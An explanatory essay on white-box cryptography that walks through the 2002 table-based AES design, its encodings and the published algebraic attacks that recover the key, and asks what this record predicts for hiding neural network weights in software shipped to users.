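# White-box cryptography and what its record predicts for hiding model weights in software

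## The problem of keeping a secret inside software that the attacker owns

White-box cryptography is the attempt to hide a secret key inside a program that the attacker has, can run and can observe at every step. The field began when Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002), at the company Cloakware, described the problem and a first solution in *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation*. Many more designs followed, but in *On the Practical Security of White-Box Cryptography*, Wang (2020) judged every published design insecure and found none with a proof of security. Some developers of neural networks now face a similar problem, because they want to run a trained model on customers' machines without revealing its weights.

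A video player shows why this is hard. A customer installs the player on her laptop and pays to watch one film. The film arrives encrypted and the player decrypts it as she watches, so the player has to contain the decryption key in some form. In ordinary cryptography, the sender and recipient protect a key from an eavesdropper. Here the customer is both the legitimate recipient and the possible attacker. She owns the laptop and can run the player under a debugger, a tool that halts a program at any instruction and displays its memory. A conventional player holds the key in memory in plain form at some point, so she needs little skill to extract it. Chow and colleagues point out that malicious software can find the key with a simple search, because its bytes look more random than most of the data around them. The key may be only 16 bytes long, so she can easily post it on a forum, and anyone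 with a copy of the encrypted film can then watch it.

This customer could watch the film anyway, so Chow and colleagues argue that the damage stays small as long as she can only go on using her own machine. But if she publishes the key, the protection fails for every customer. They had pay-television boxes, video on demand and copy protection in mind, and Wang adds mobile payment. The method suits keys that seldom change, and it makes programs much larger and slower. Chow and colleagues therefore suggest using it for a key that only decrypts other keys, where the slowness hardly matters.

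### What the attacker sees and may change

Cryptographers classify attackers by what they can observe and alter. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows the algorithm but not the key, and she sees the inputs and outputs. In stronger versions she also chooses the inputs, and may base each one on earlier outputs. In every version, she cannot observe or alter the computation itself.

Real devices reveal more than that. A smartcard may take slightly longer or draw slightly more current for some key bits than for others, and an attacker with an oscilloscope can measure the difference. She can also disturb the chip at the right moment to cause an error, then compare the faulty output with the correct one. In this setting, called gray-box, the attacker has a partial and usually noisy view of the device's internals and some crude ability to interfere with them.

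In the white-box setting, the attacker has everything except the key. Chow and colleagues define the setting by three conditions: the attacker's software runs with full privileges on the same machine as the cipher, she can observe the program as it executes with the real key, and she can see and alter all its internal details. For example, she can pause the program halfway through a block, change one byte, and let it continue.

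An attacker in the white-box setting need not use all these powers. She can record the values a program handles and analyse them statistically without working out how the program is built. Wang calls this a gray-box attack and notes that such recordings have none of the noise found in measurements on a chip. Researchers adapted smartcard attacks to software and broke many white-box programs with little effort. Chow and colleagues had expected those attacks to become obsolete in this setting, because an attacker who can see the computation does not need a power profile.

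### One round of AES

Most of the designs and attacks concern a single block cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). A block cipher uses a key to turn a fixed-length block of data into another block of the same length, and anyone with the key can reverse the process. Dworkin, Barker and colleagues (2001) specified AES for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2023) revised the text of the standard but left the algorithm unchanged. AES works on 128-bit blocks with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and the version with 128-bit keys is called AES-128.

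Muir (2013), in *A Tutorial on White-box AES*, describes AES-128 as a series of updates to a state of 16 bytes, which holds the plaintext at the start and the ciphertext at the end. A public procedure expands the key into eleven round keys of 16 bytes each, k₀ to k₁₀, and k₀ is the key itself. The updates use four steps:

- **AddRoundKey** combines each byte of the state with the matching byte of a round key by exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree.
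- **SubBytes** looks up each byte in a fixed public table S of 256 entries, the S-box, and puts the entry in its place.
- **ShiftRows** rearranges the 16 bytes in a fixed order. Bytes 0, 5, 10 and 15 become the first four, and so on.
- **MixColumns** takes four bytes at a time and multiplies them by a fixed 4 × 4 matrix, so that each new byte depends on all four old ones. The arithmetic is that of a finite field with 256 elements, in which adding two bytes means taking their exclusive-or.

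Encryption begins with one AddRoundKey, using k₀. Each of the next nine rounds applies SubBytes, ShiftRows, MixColumns and AddRoundKey. The tenth and final round omits MixColumns. Decryption undoes the steps in reverse order.

Only AddRoundKey uses the key, and everything else is public. SubBytes is the only step that resists linear algebra. ShiftRows and MixColumns are linear, so L(x ⊕ y) = L(x) ⊕ L(y) for all inputs, and AddRoundKey adds a constant. An attacker who can reduce a protected program to its linear parts can use standard tools for the rest of the attack.

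The attacker also benefits because each byte of the state initially depends on only one byte of the key. Straight after the first SubBytes, a state byte equals S(p ⊕ k), where p is one byte of the plaintext and k is one byte of the key. A black-box attacker who tries every key faces 2¹²⁸ of them, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who can test guesses about S(p ⊕ k) separately for each position needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. With an unprotected program and a debugger, she needs no guesses, because she can read a byte before and after AddRoundKey and exclusive-or the two values to get the key byte.

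### Security goals and code lifting

It is not obvious what "secure" should mean for a program in the attacker's hands. Saxena and Wyseur (2008), in *On White-Box Cryptography and Obfuscation*, tied any white-box claim to a pair, a scheme together with a particular notion of security. A year later Saxena, Wyseur and Preneel (2009) showed why the notion has to be part of the claim. For most interesting programs, encryption algorithms among them, there are notions of security that hold against an attacker with black-box access and cannot hold against one with white-box access. They had a positive result as well, an obfuscator for a symmetric encryption scheme, that is, for a scheme that uses one key both to encrypt and to decrypt. (An obfuscator is a tool that rewrites a program into an unintelligible one with the same function.)

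In 2013, Delerablée, Lepoint, Paillier and Rivain defined separate goals for symmetric ciphers, which Wang reviews. The minimal goal is resistance to key extraction, which they call unbreakability. It means that nobody who holds the program can compute the key from it.

One-wayness is a stronger requirement. A program that encrypts is one-way if its holder cannot use it to decrypt, and vice versa. Ordinary AES lacks this property because the same key encrypts and decrypts. A one-way encryption program would amount to a public-key system, since its owner could publish it and let anyone encrypt messages that only she could read. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, recall that Diffie and Hellman gave this idea as a reason to believe that public-key encryption might exist, before anyone had a candidate.

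A large program is incompressible if nobody can derive from it a much smaller program with the same function. A vendor might ship a decryption program of several gigabytes so that pirates find it awkward to pass around, which works only if they can't shrink it. Traceability means that the vendor can tell from a pirated copy which customer leaked it, because each customer receives a slightly different copy.

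Some of these goals imply the minimal one, resistance to key extraction. A one-way program must resist key extraction because anyone who extracts the key can both encrypt and decrypt. An incompressible program must resist it too, because the key and a textbook AES routine together make a very small program. Resistance to key extraction is a weaker goal because it doesn't guarantee that a program is one-way or incompressible.

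Suppose the vendor of the video player could hide the key so well that no amount of analysis would recover one bit of it. A customer could still copy the decryption component, a file of perhaps 20 megabytes, out of the player and send it to a friend. The friend could then write a short script that feeds the encrypted film into the component block by block and saves the output. This would decrypt the film without either of them learning anything about the key. Copying the whole program and using it unchanged is called code lifting. Hiding the key perfectly would only force pirates to share the 20-megabyte component instead of a 16-byte key.

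To counter lifting, Chow and colleagues proposed that the surrounding application pass data to the cipher in one secret encoding and take the result back in another, so that the lifted component alone no longer computes AES. Wang objects that this changes the cipher, while many uses must follow a predefined standard. He lists other remedies researchers have suggested, such as binding the program to a password, biometric data or a physical property of the device. Incompressibility and traceability also belong on this list. They make lifting laborious or risky for the pirate, but they don't stop the lifted program from working.

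### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Skeptics of white-box cryptography often cite a theorem that Barak and colleagues first presented in 2001, a year before the first white-box design. They proved that no obfuscator can turn every program into a "virtual black box", meaning a version from which anyone can efficiently compute only what she could also compute by feeding inputs to the original and reading its outputs. Their proof constructs a family of programs that no obfuscator can protect. Roughly, each program in the family contains a secret and releases it only when its input is itself a program that passes a certain test, which every working version of the original passes. Someone who holds a working version, however scrambled, can feed it to itself and collect the secret. Someone with only input-output access has no such program to feed in and learns next to nothing. The theorem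 therefore rules out an obfuscator that works on all programs, but not one that protects a particular function such as AES. Muir considers it a mistake to cite the theorem against white-box AES, since there is no evidence that the common block ciphers belong to the family that cannot be obfuscated. A vendor also doesn't strictly need a virtual black box, because a program could reveal something about its workings and still keep the key secret.

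Barak and colleagues also constructed encryption schemes that meet the standard definitions of security, yet anyone who has any program that encrypts with the key can recover the key from it. The schemes are contrived, but they show that a cipher can meet those definitions and still be unsafe to distribute as a program. In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, Goldwasser and Kalai argued that the problem is unlikely to be limited to contrived examples, at least when the attacker has some information besides the obfuscated program.

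A single table listing the AES output for each of the 2¹²⁸ possible blocks under one key would hide that key perfectly. It would reveal nothing beyond inputs and outputs, because it would contain nothing else. But the table would be too large to use, at about 5.4 × 10³⁹ bytes by Chow and colleagues' estimate. Nobody has settled whether a program of practical size can come close to the same protection.

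### Neural networks on other people's machines

The secret in a neural network is far bigger than a key. A network computes in layers. In the basic case a layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a fixed list b, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ to each entry of the result:

y = φ(Wx + b)

A common choice of φ replaces every negative number with zero. The network needs φ because without it (and leaving b aside), two successive layers would compute W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x. A single matrix could then replace both, and a deep stack of layers could compute no more than one layer can.

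The entries of W and b are the weights. Training adjusts them gradually until the network's outputs fit many examples. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights, and a large language model contains hundreds of matrices about that size. The program that multiplies the matrices is short by comparison, and its general form is often public. A model resembles AES in that the procedure is known and the value lies in the numbers.

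Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights and uses a much smaller set of new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general language model on its discharge letters, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop it refusing dangerous requests. Both need only a small fraction of the computing used in the original training, and both ordinarily require the weights unless the developer does the fine-tuning. A person who obtains the weights can therefore change the model as well as run it.

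How exposed the weights are depends on how the developer delivers the model. A developer that serves a model over a network keeps the weights on computers it controls. The user sends a request and receives an answer, which puts her roughly in the black-box setting. A developer that ships the model puts the weights on the user's phone, in her car or on her company's servers. There are good reasons to ship: the model works offline, it responds without a trip over the network, and private data never leaves the device. But the user is then exactly where the film customer was, with the program on her own machine and a debugger at hand. (Machine-learning researchers also speak of a "white-box attack", but they mean an attack by someone who already knows the weights.)

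One response is to keep the secret in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory the device's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor blocks access by other software, usually including the operating system. A vendor can decrypt a film or run a model there, provided that every customer has a suitable chip and the isolation holds.

Weight obfuscation is meant to protect a model without relying on the chip. It transforms the stored weights so that the program still works but the original weights are no longer visible. A white-box implementation of AES does much the same with a key. Cryptographers failed to hide 16 bytes in a program, so perhaps nobody will hide billions of weights in one, but the resemblance alone does not establish that. A key is short and worthless with one bit wrong, whereas weights are bulky and a thief may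 be content with an approximate copy. It is not obvious which of these facts help the defender. How far do more than two decades of designs and breaks in white-box cryptography support a prediction about hiding model weights in software, and against which kinds of attack?

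## How the 2002 design hides an AES key in lookup tables

A single table of every AES output would be too large to store, so Chow and colleagues tried to approximate it with about 3,000 small tables that together compute the cipher. A generator program produces the tables from the key and random numbers. The customer receives the tables and a short routine that looks up values in them. The random numbers differ on every run, so a vendor can give each customer different tables for the same key.

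Muir first builds the design without any protection and then adds the protections one at a time. This section follows the same order because each protection counters a particular attack.

### AES as a network of tables

The usual description of AES ends each round with AddRoundKey. Muir regroups the steps, without changing the result, so that each key addition comes just before the S-box. The AddRoundKey that precedes round 1 moves into round 1, and the one at the end of each round moves to the start of the next. SubBytes treats all bytes alike, so it can swap places with ShiftRows, which only moves bytes. AddRoundKey can also swap places with ShiftRows if the round key's bytes move in the same way. Rounds 1 to 9 now consist of ShiftRows, AddRoundKey, SubBytes and MixColumns, in that order. The final round has no MixColumns and ends with an extra AddRoundKey that uses k₁₀.

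The key addition and the S-box both work on one byte at a time, so a table with 256 entries can do both:

T(x) = S(x ⊕ k)

Here k is the round-key byte for that position. Chow and colleagues call such a table a T-box. There is one for each of the 16 positions in each of the ten rounds, 160 in all. Those in the final round also XOR the matching byte of k₁₀ into their output, so the key no longer appears anywhere as a separate number.

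MixColumns is harder, because it combines four bytes, and a table with four bytes of input would need 2³² entries. Its linearity offers a way round this. If z₀ to z₃ are the bytes that leave four T-boxes, MixColumns equals the exclusive-or of four contributions:

(02·z₀, 01·z₀, 01·z₀, 03·z₀) ⊕ (03·z₁, 02·z₁, 01·z₁, 01·z₁) ⊕ (01·z₂, 03·z₂, 02·z₂, 01·z₂) ⊕ (01·z₃, 01·z₃, 03·z₃, 02·z₃)

The numbers 01, 02 and 03 are the entries of the public MixColumns matrix, and the dot is multiplication in the AES field. Each bracket depends on a single byte, so a table of 256 four-byte entries can hold it. The designers merge this table with the T-box before it. A merged table takes one byte of the state, adds the key byte, applies the S-box and returns a four-byte contribution. Rounds 1 to 9 need 144 merged tables, and the final round keeps its 16 T-boxes.

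Combining four contributions takes three exclusive-ors of 32-bit values. A processor could do each with a single instruction, but the design uses tables because the values will later carry secret encodings, and an ordinary exclusive-or of two encoded values would give nonsense. An XOR table takes two nibbles (four bits each) and returns one, so it has 256 entries. A table for whole bytes would have 65,536. Each 32-bit exclusive-or uses eight XOR tables, and nine rounds need 864.

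The cipher now consists entirely of lookups and rearrangements of bytes, with 256 KB of tables, but this doesn't protect the key. Suppose the merged table for the first byte of the state contains the key byte 2B. (In hexadecimal, a byte is written as two digits from 0 to F, one per nibble.) The attacker looks up the input 00. The S-box output is S(2B) = F1, so the table returns F1 multiplied by 02, 01, 01 and 03, which is F9, F1, F1 and 08. The second byte is the plain S-box output, so she finds F1 in the public S-box and reads the key byte from its position, 2B. Sixteen lookups in round 1, one for each key byte, give her the whole AES-128 key.

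### Encodings that cancel between tables

An encoding is a secret invertible map. For a nibble, it is simply a secret rearrangement of the 16 possible values. To protect a table T, the generator picks an input encoding f and an output encoding g and stores

T′ = g ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

The symbol ∘ joins functions, and the rightmost acts first. T′ therefore decodes its input, applies T and encodes the result. The program stores only the finished list of outputs, so the attacker never sees these as separate steps. If the output of T feeds a table R, the generator stores R′ = h ∘ R ∘ g⁻¹, and g cancels:

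R′ ∘ T′ = (h ∘ R ∘ g⁻¹) ∘ (g ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹) = h ∘ (R ∘ T) ∘ f⁻¹

An attacker who pauses the program between the two lookups sees g(T(x)) instead of T(x).

The XOR tables limit each encoding to 4 bits. Each table takes one nibble from each of two earlier tables and must decode each nibble without using the adjacent nibble from the same value. A byte therefore has two separate 4-bit encodings, and a 32-bit value has eight. Each encoding is one of the 16! permutations of 16 values, about 2.09 × 10¹³. Only 322,560 of these are affine, meaning a linear map followed by the addition of a constant, so a random encoding is almost certainly nonlinear.

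Chow and colleagues merged each T-box with its MixColumns table. Keeping the tables separate, with a full 8-bit encoding between them, would have taken more space and time without adding security. An attacker could look values up in both tables in succession and record the combined result, in which the encoding cancels.

### A single table fits every key

With its encodings in place, one table on its own reveals nothing about its key byte. A toy version with 2-bit values shows why. Let the public S-box send 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 3, 0 and 2, and let the secret key be 2. The generator picks f and g at random:

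| Input x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(x), public | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| T(x) = S(x ⊕ 2) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| f⁻¹(x), secret | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| g(x), secret | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| T′(x) = g(T(f⁻¹(x))) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

f⁻¹ turns the input 0 into 1, T turns 1 into 2, and g turns 2 into 0, so the first entry of T′ is 0. The program contains only the bottom row.

The attacker therefore has the list 0, 3, 2, 1 and wants the key. She can try all four keys, but for each one there is an input decoding that produces exactly this list, even with g unchanged:

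| Key guess | f⁻¹ at inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 | Resulting T′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, 0, 2 | 0, 3, 2, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0, 1, 3 | 0, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 3, 1 | 0, 3, 2, 1 |

The S-box receives f⁻¹(x) ⊕ k, so changing the key has no effect if every value of f⁻¹ is XORed with the same value as the key. If g can also vary, each key fits the table with exactly 24 pairs of encodings, one for each possible f. The generator chose its encodings at random, so all four keys remain equally likely, and no amount of computation can determine which one it used.

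The same argument works at full size. Exclusive-or with a key byte acts on each nibble separately, so two 4-bit encodings can absorb any change of key byte. Muir notes that all 256 possible key bytes lead to the same list of encoded tables. A merged table in round 2 has two input encodings and eight output encodings. If the input encodings stay fixed, each of the (16!)⁸ choices of output encodings gives a different table, so the list has at least (16!)⁸, or about 2³⁵⁴, entries. Counting every choice of input encodings as well gives an upper limit of (16!)¹⁰, or about 2⁴⁴².

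In *A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications*, Chow, Eisen and colleagues call this property local security. They compare it to the one-time pad, a cipher in which any message could have produced any ciphertext, and conclude that an attack has to look at more than one table.

A one-time pad is safe only if it is used once. In the AES design, each internal encoding occurs in at least two tables, because one table applies it and another removes it. The argument for local security depends on f and g varying freely, but in the real program the attacker can reject any f that does not fit the preceding table and any g that does not fit the following one. Local security therefore gives no guarantee about two connected tables or the full set of 3,000.

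The XOR tables constrain the encodings most. Chow and colleagues define a table's white-box ambiguity as the number of different constructions that produce exactly that table. They estimated it at about 2⁴⁸ for an XOR table, by far the lowest figure in the design. They calculated that an attacker could try that many constructions in three days on a 1 GHz processor, but they saw no way to recognise the right one. They accepted the risk because they expected the tables to protect a film or book for only a limited time.

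That estimate, extrapolated from smaller tables, is too high. Suppose two sets of encodings give the same XOR table, and let γ translate the decoded output under one set into the decoded output under the other. Then γ(a ⊕ b) = γ(a) ⊕ γ(b) ⊕ γ(0) for all a and b, so γ is affine. There are 20,160 invertible linear maps on four bits and 16 × 16 choices of constants, so only about 5.2 million sets of encodings, or roughly 2²², fit the table. A 2-bit model does not show the difference between affine maps and arbitrary rearrangements, because every rearrangement of 2-bit values is affine. One XOR table therefore greatly narrows down its possible encodings, even though the key table beside it reveals nothing about the key.

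### Frequency counts and mixing bijections

Chow and colleagues found a practical attack on a weakened version of their design that used only encodings for protection. Muir works through the attack in detail.

The S-box can be arranged as a 16 × 16 array in which the left nibble of the input selects the row and the right nibble selects the column. The input encodings and the key addition only reorder the rows and columns, and the output encodings only relabel the nibbles inside the entries. Neither changes the pattern of repetitions within a row. In the first row of the S-box, for example, the left nibbles 6 and 7 occur four times each, F occurs twice, six other values occur once, and the remaining seven don't occur. Relabelling the nibbles doesn't change these counts, and Chow and colleagues call the list of counts in descending order a frequency signature. A merged table contains the S-box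 output multiplied by 01, 02 and 03, and the signatures of these three versions together distinguish every row and every column of the array.

The attacker takes a merged table from round 2, fixes the encoded left nibble of the input and runs through all 16 values of the right one. She uses the signatures of the results to identify which row of the S-box she has found. She does this for every row and column to learn which S-box entry lies behind each position in the table. She can then read off the output encodings. For example, the entry in row 0 and column 0 is 63, so the table's output at that position gives the encoded forms of 6 and 3.

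She still lacks the key byte, because the signatures identify the row after the key addition. She knows the combined effect of the input encoding and the key but cannot separate them, as local security requires. But she can now decode the inputs of the XOR tables that follow and use them to work out those tables' output encodings. The output encodings at the end of round 2 are also the input encodings for round 3, where she repeats the frequency count to find the output encodings. Once she has decoded both the inputs and outputs of a table, she can read its key byte as easily as from an unprotected table. The AES key expansion is public and reversible, so she can compute the original AES-128 key from one complete round key.

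Mixing bijections are the designers' answer to this attack. A mixing bijection is a secret invertible linear map, in practice a matrix of bits, that makes each output bit depend on several input bits. The generator applies these maps before the nibble encodings. In rounds 2 to 10, each byte arrives at its key table in a form that a secret 8 × 8 matrix L has scrambled, and the table first undoes L. In rounds 1 to 9, the four merged tables that contribute to the same four bytes also share a 32 × 32 matrix MB on their outputs. If Ty is the MixColumns part of a merged table, the table in an inner round computes

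MB ∘ Ty ∘ T ∘ L⁻¹

and the nibble encodings go on top. An output nibble now mixes bits from all over the four-byte contribution, so its frequencies no longer match those of the S-box.

MB has to be linear because its output still passes through exclusive-ors. Since MB(a) ⊕ MB(b) = MB(a ⊕ b), the tables can add up scrambled contributions and obtain the scrambled sum. The program must then remove MB before the next round without exposing a plain value, so it uses four more tables for each group of four bytes. Each holds a strip of the inverse matrix, combined with the matrices L that the next round expects. Another 24 XOR tables per group add up the results. Mixing bijections therefore double the number of tables in rounds 1 to 9.

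The choice of matrices can also leak information. If the part of a matrix that feeds one output nibble contains only zeros, that nibble never changes, and the attacker learns how its encoding represents 0. Chow and colleagues recommended building MB from invertible 4 × 4 blocks to avoid this. Muir doubts that this helps, because the tables contain products of MB with other matrices, and the blocks of a product need not be invertible. Chow and colleagues also proposed min-loss encoding, in which several encoded values may stand for the same plain value, to hide where a table loses more information than its size requires.

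With mixing bijections, Chow and colleagues count about 2⁷⁶⁹ ways to construct one key table. They compare such numbers to the number of possible keys of a cipher, but that number measures an attacker's work only if she has no shortcut. Here she has one, because the mixing bijection MB cancels within a single round. It therefore has no effect if she treats all the tables that compute four output bytes as one function. Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi used this in 2004 in the first algebraic break of the design.

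### External encodings

The encodings described so far all cancel inside the cipher, so the program still accepts plain input and returns plain output. External encodings, which the designers proposed against code lifting, remove these two points of access. If Dₖ is AES decryption under the key k, the protected program computes

D′ₖ = G ∘ Dₖ ∘ F⁻¹

where F and G are secret invertible maps on whole blocks. In the case of the video player, the server applies F to the encrypted film before sending it. The decryption tables turn F(x) into G(Dₖ(x)), and the part of the player that displays the film removes G. Chow and colleagues also suggest merging the first and last tables with neighbouring steps of the application, so that the cipher has no clear boundary at which to cut it out.

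The safety of the key also depends on these encodings. Without them, an attacker can feed chosen plain bytes into round 1. The round's output is still encoded, but she can tell when two outputs agree because an encoding is a one-to-one mapping. For one group of four bytes, she looks for two inputs that differ in every byte but give outputs that agree in three of the four bytes.

Let y₀ to y₃ be the differences between the two inputs after the S-boxes. Each byte on which the outputs agree gives her a linear equation, such as

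01·y₀ ⊕ 02·y₁ ⊕ 03·y₂ ⊕ 01·y₃ = 0

The attacker has three equations for four unknowns, so y₃ determines the other three differences. A key guess that fits must produce these differences from the two known inputs, and very few guesses do. Chow and colleagues put the remaining candidates for the four key bytes at no more than 256, down from 2³². The same method narrows the other three groups, which leaves 256⁴ = 2³² candidates for the whole key, the figure Muir reports. An ordinary computer can try all 4.3 billion of them. The attacker can also use more chosen inputs to eliminate wrong guesses within each group, and Chow and colleagues estimated that she would then need about 2¹³ encryptions of a single round to find a complete round key.

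A program that must follow the AES standard cannot use external encodings, so it lacks one of the protections the designers relied on to hide the key.

### The size of the tables

Muir's version takes 508 KB, while Chow and colleagues gave 770,048 bytes, or 752 KB, for theirs. The difference comes from the external encodings:

| Tables | Bytes each | Number in Muir | Number in Chow and colleagues |
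|---|---|---|---|
| Key tables and tables that remove MB, rounds 1 to 9 | 1,024 | 288 | 288 |
| XOR tables, rounds 1 to 9 | 128 | 1,728 | 1,728 |
| T-boxes of the final round | 256 | 16 | none (merged) |
| Tables for external encodings | 4,096 | none | 32 |
| XOR tables for external encodings | 128 | none | 960 |
| All tables | | 2,032 | 3,008 |

To keep his explanation simple, Muir encodes each input and output byte separately and folds these encodings into tables the program already needs. Chow and colleagues mix all 128 bits of the block at each end of the cipher. This takes two large matrix multiplications, each with its own tables and exclusive-ors. The tables for the output mixing incorporate the 16 T-boxes of the final round.

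Chow and colleagues compared their program with the fast table-based version of AES by its inventors, Daemen and Rijmen, which needs 4,352 bytes of tables and about 300 operations per block. The white-box program uses about 177 times as much memory and makes 3,104 lookups per block. This overhead is easier to accept for a 16-byte key than for billions of weights.

### The companion design for DES

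The same four researchers applied these ideas to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an older cipher with a 56-bit key and 16 rounds, each of which leaves half of the block unchanged. Its S-boxes turn six bits into four, and an encoded table that loses information leaks facts about its contents. Chow and colleagues therefore widened each S-box to an invertible table with eight bits in and eight bits out, which returns the S-box result and copies of four input bits. Four extra tables per round carry the remaining bits, so twelve tables of equal size process a 96-bit state, which helps conceal the unchanged half. Encoded linear maps, cut into 4-bit pieces, connect the rounds. Each widened table is locally secure, but the researchers themselves broke the version without external encodings. They guessed six key bits at a time and used each guess to predict one output bit of a first-round S-box.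 They then sorted chosen plaintexts into two groups by that bit and recorded the encoded inputs to a second-round table that depends on it. If the guess is right, the two groups never produce the same encoded input; if it is wrong, they usually do. The attack needed about 2¹³ encryptions and found the key in under ten seconds. Jacob, Boneh and Felten had also broken a version without external encodings, by injecting errors. The researchers knew of no attack on the version with external encodings, but they had no proof that it was secure.

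## Algebraic attacks that strip off the encodings

Each key table in the 2002 AES design hides its key byte perfectly from an attacker who looks only at that table, but an attacker who joins tables together learns much more. *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation* (Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi, 2005) describes an attack, first presented in 2004, that joins all the tables of a round, recovers the encodings at the round's edges and extracts the AES-128 key in fewer than 2³⁰ (about a billion) steps. This is a structural attack, which uses algebra and the known layout of a design to strip off its secret encodings. Similar attacks defeated most of the designs that followed.

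### One round as four small functions

The attacker runs, in order, all the tables that turn four bytes of the state into four bytes for the next round, and ignores the intermediate values. MB and the encodings between these tables cancel, leaving only one secret map on each input byte and one on each output byte.

Let Pᵢ be the secret map that decodes the input byte xᵢ, and let Qᵢ be the secret map that encodes the output byte yᵢ. The first output byte is

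y₀ = Q₀(02·T₀(P₀(x₀)) ⊕ 03·T₁(P₁(x₁)) ⊕ 01·T₂(P₂(x₂)) ⊕ 01·T₃(P₃(x₃)))

where Tᵢ(x) = S(x ⊕ kᵢ), as before. The other three output bytes use the remaining rows of the MixColumns matrix. Each Q consists of an 8-bit mixing bijection and two 4-bit encodings, but Billet and colleagues don't need to know that. They treat it as an arbitrary rearrangement of the 256 byte values.

The encodings must cancel between rounds, so each Q is the inverse of a P in the next round, and an attacker who learns one also learns the other. She can also feed any bytes into the tables of round 3 or 4 without running the earlier rounds. External encodings affect only the two ends of the cipher, so they offer little protection.

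### Recovering an encoding from 256 maps

The attacker sets x₁, x₂ and x₃ to 00, runs x₀ through its 256 values and records y₀. She calls the resulting table f₀₀. Then she changes x₁ to 01 and records a second table, f₀₁. The three fixed bytes contribute only a constant to each table:

f₀₀(x₀) = Q₀(02·T₀(P₀(x₀)) ⊕ β₀₀)

f₀₁(x₀) = Q₀(02·T₀(P₀(x₀)) ⊕ β₀₁)

She knows neither constant. But she can read f₀₀ backwards to get its inverse, and then apply f₀₁:

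f₀₁ ∘ f₀₀⁻¹ = Q₀ ∘ (⊕β) ∘ Q₀⁻¹, with β = β₀₀ ⊕ β₀₁

The key byte, the S-box and the input encoding all cancel out, so the combined map decodes a byte, XORs it with β and encodes it again. Repeating this for every value of x₁ gives the attacker 256 such maps, one for each possible β, but she doesn't know which map belongs to which β.

She does know how the maps combine. Applying the map for β and then the map for β′ has the same effect as applying the map for β ⊕ β′. The 256 maps therefore form a group with the same structure as the 8-bit strings under exclusive-or, and eight suitable maps generate all the others. She labels eight such maps 01, 02, 04 and so on up to 80, and labels every other map with the exclusive-or of the labels of the maps that produce it. A single linear map L converts these labels, which are usually wrong, into the true values of β.

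Finally, she looks up where each map sends the byte 00. The map with label u sends it to

Q̃₀(u) = Q₀(L(u) ⊕ Q₀⁻¹(00))

This gives her a complete table for Q̃₀ = Q₀ ∘ A, so she has recovered Q₀ up to an unknown affine map A.

In a 3-bit example, suppose the secret Q sends the values 0 through 7 to 3, 0, 5, 6, 1, 7, 2 and 4, respectively. The attacker has eight maps and can tell them apart by where they send 0. She gives label 1 to the map that sends 0 to 1, and label 2 to the map that sends 0 to 2. Their composition sends 0 to 6, so that map gets label 3. The map that sends 0 to 3 is still unlabelled, so she gives it label 4. The last three labels follow by composition.

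| Label u | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the map sends 0, which is Q̃(u) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| True β, unknown to her | 0 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| A(u) = β ⊕ 1, unknown to her | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

Applying Q to the bottom row gives the row for Q̃. For example, A(3) is 3 and Q(3) is 6, so Q̃(3) is 6. Q is not affine, but the attacker now has a table that differs from Q only by the affine map A.

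For full bytes, Billet and colleagues say this step takes at most 2²⁴ operations per encoding, enough to compare each of 256 tables, entry by entry, with 256 others.

### From affine encodings to the key

The attacker now applies the inverse of Q̃ᵢ to each output byte, which leaves only an affine encoding. She does the same to the round's inputs, using what she learned from the previous round. The only nonlinear parts left are the S-boxes, which are public.

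Write what remains of each output encoding as Qᵢ(x) = Mᵢ(x) ⊕ qᵢ, where Mᵢ is an 8 × 8 matrix of bits and qᵢ a constant. The attacker varies x₀ alone and compares y₀ with y₁. Both are affine functions of the same hidden byte T₀(P₀(x₀)), so some affine map turns y₁ into y₀. It has 64 unknown matrix entries and 8 unknown constant bits, and the 256 observed pairs give 2,048 linear equations for them. Its matrix is M₀ ∘ (02/01) ∘ M₁⁻¹, where the fraction stands for multiplication by that element of the AES field. Varying x₁ instead gives M₀ ∘ (03/02) ∘ M₁⁻¹. If she multiplies one matrix by the inverse of the other, M₁ cancels and she has

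M₀ ∘ (04/03) ∘ M₀⁻¹

If a careful vendor has shuffled the bytes of the state, the attacker doesn't know which MixColumns coefficient goes with which byte, so she may not know that the constant is 04/03. But only 16 constants are possible, and the matrix's characteristic polynomial, which does not depend on M₀, narrows them to at most two. She can then solve 64 linear equations to find M₀ up to multiplication by an unknown nonzero byte γ.

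The attacker uses the S-box to find γ. She guesses a multiplier δ and a constant c, uses them to undo Q₀ while x₀ varies, and applies the inverse S-box to the result. If the guess is right, she gets P₀(x₀) ⊕ k₀, which is affine. A wrong guess leaves a function of the form S⁻¹(δ′·S(z) ⊕ c′) in the result, and Billet and colleagues verified by exhaustive search that this function is never affine. Testing all 2¹⁶ pairs, with up to 2⁸ lookups each, takes at most 2²⁴ lookups. She does the same for the other three input bytes. Two of the MixColumns coefficients in each row are 01, so two of the four multipliers are equal, and their inverse is γ. The constants she has found also give her q₀.

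The attacker now knows P₀(x₀) ⊕ k₀. She also knows P₀, because it is the inverse of an encoding she recovered from the previous round. She evaluates both at 00 and XORs the results to get the key byte k₀.

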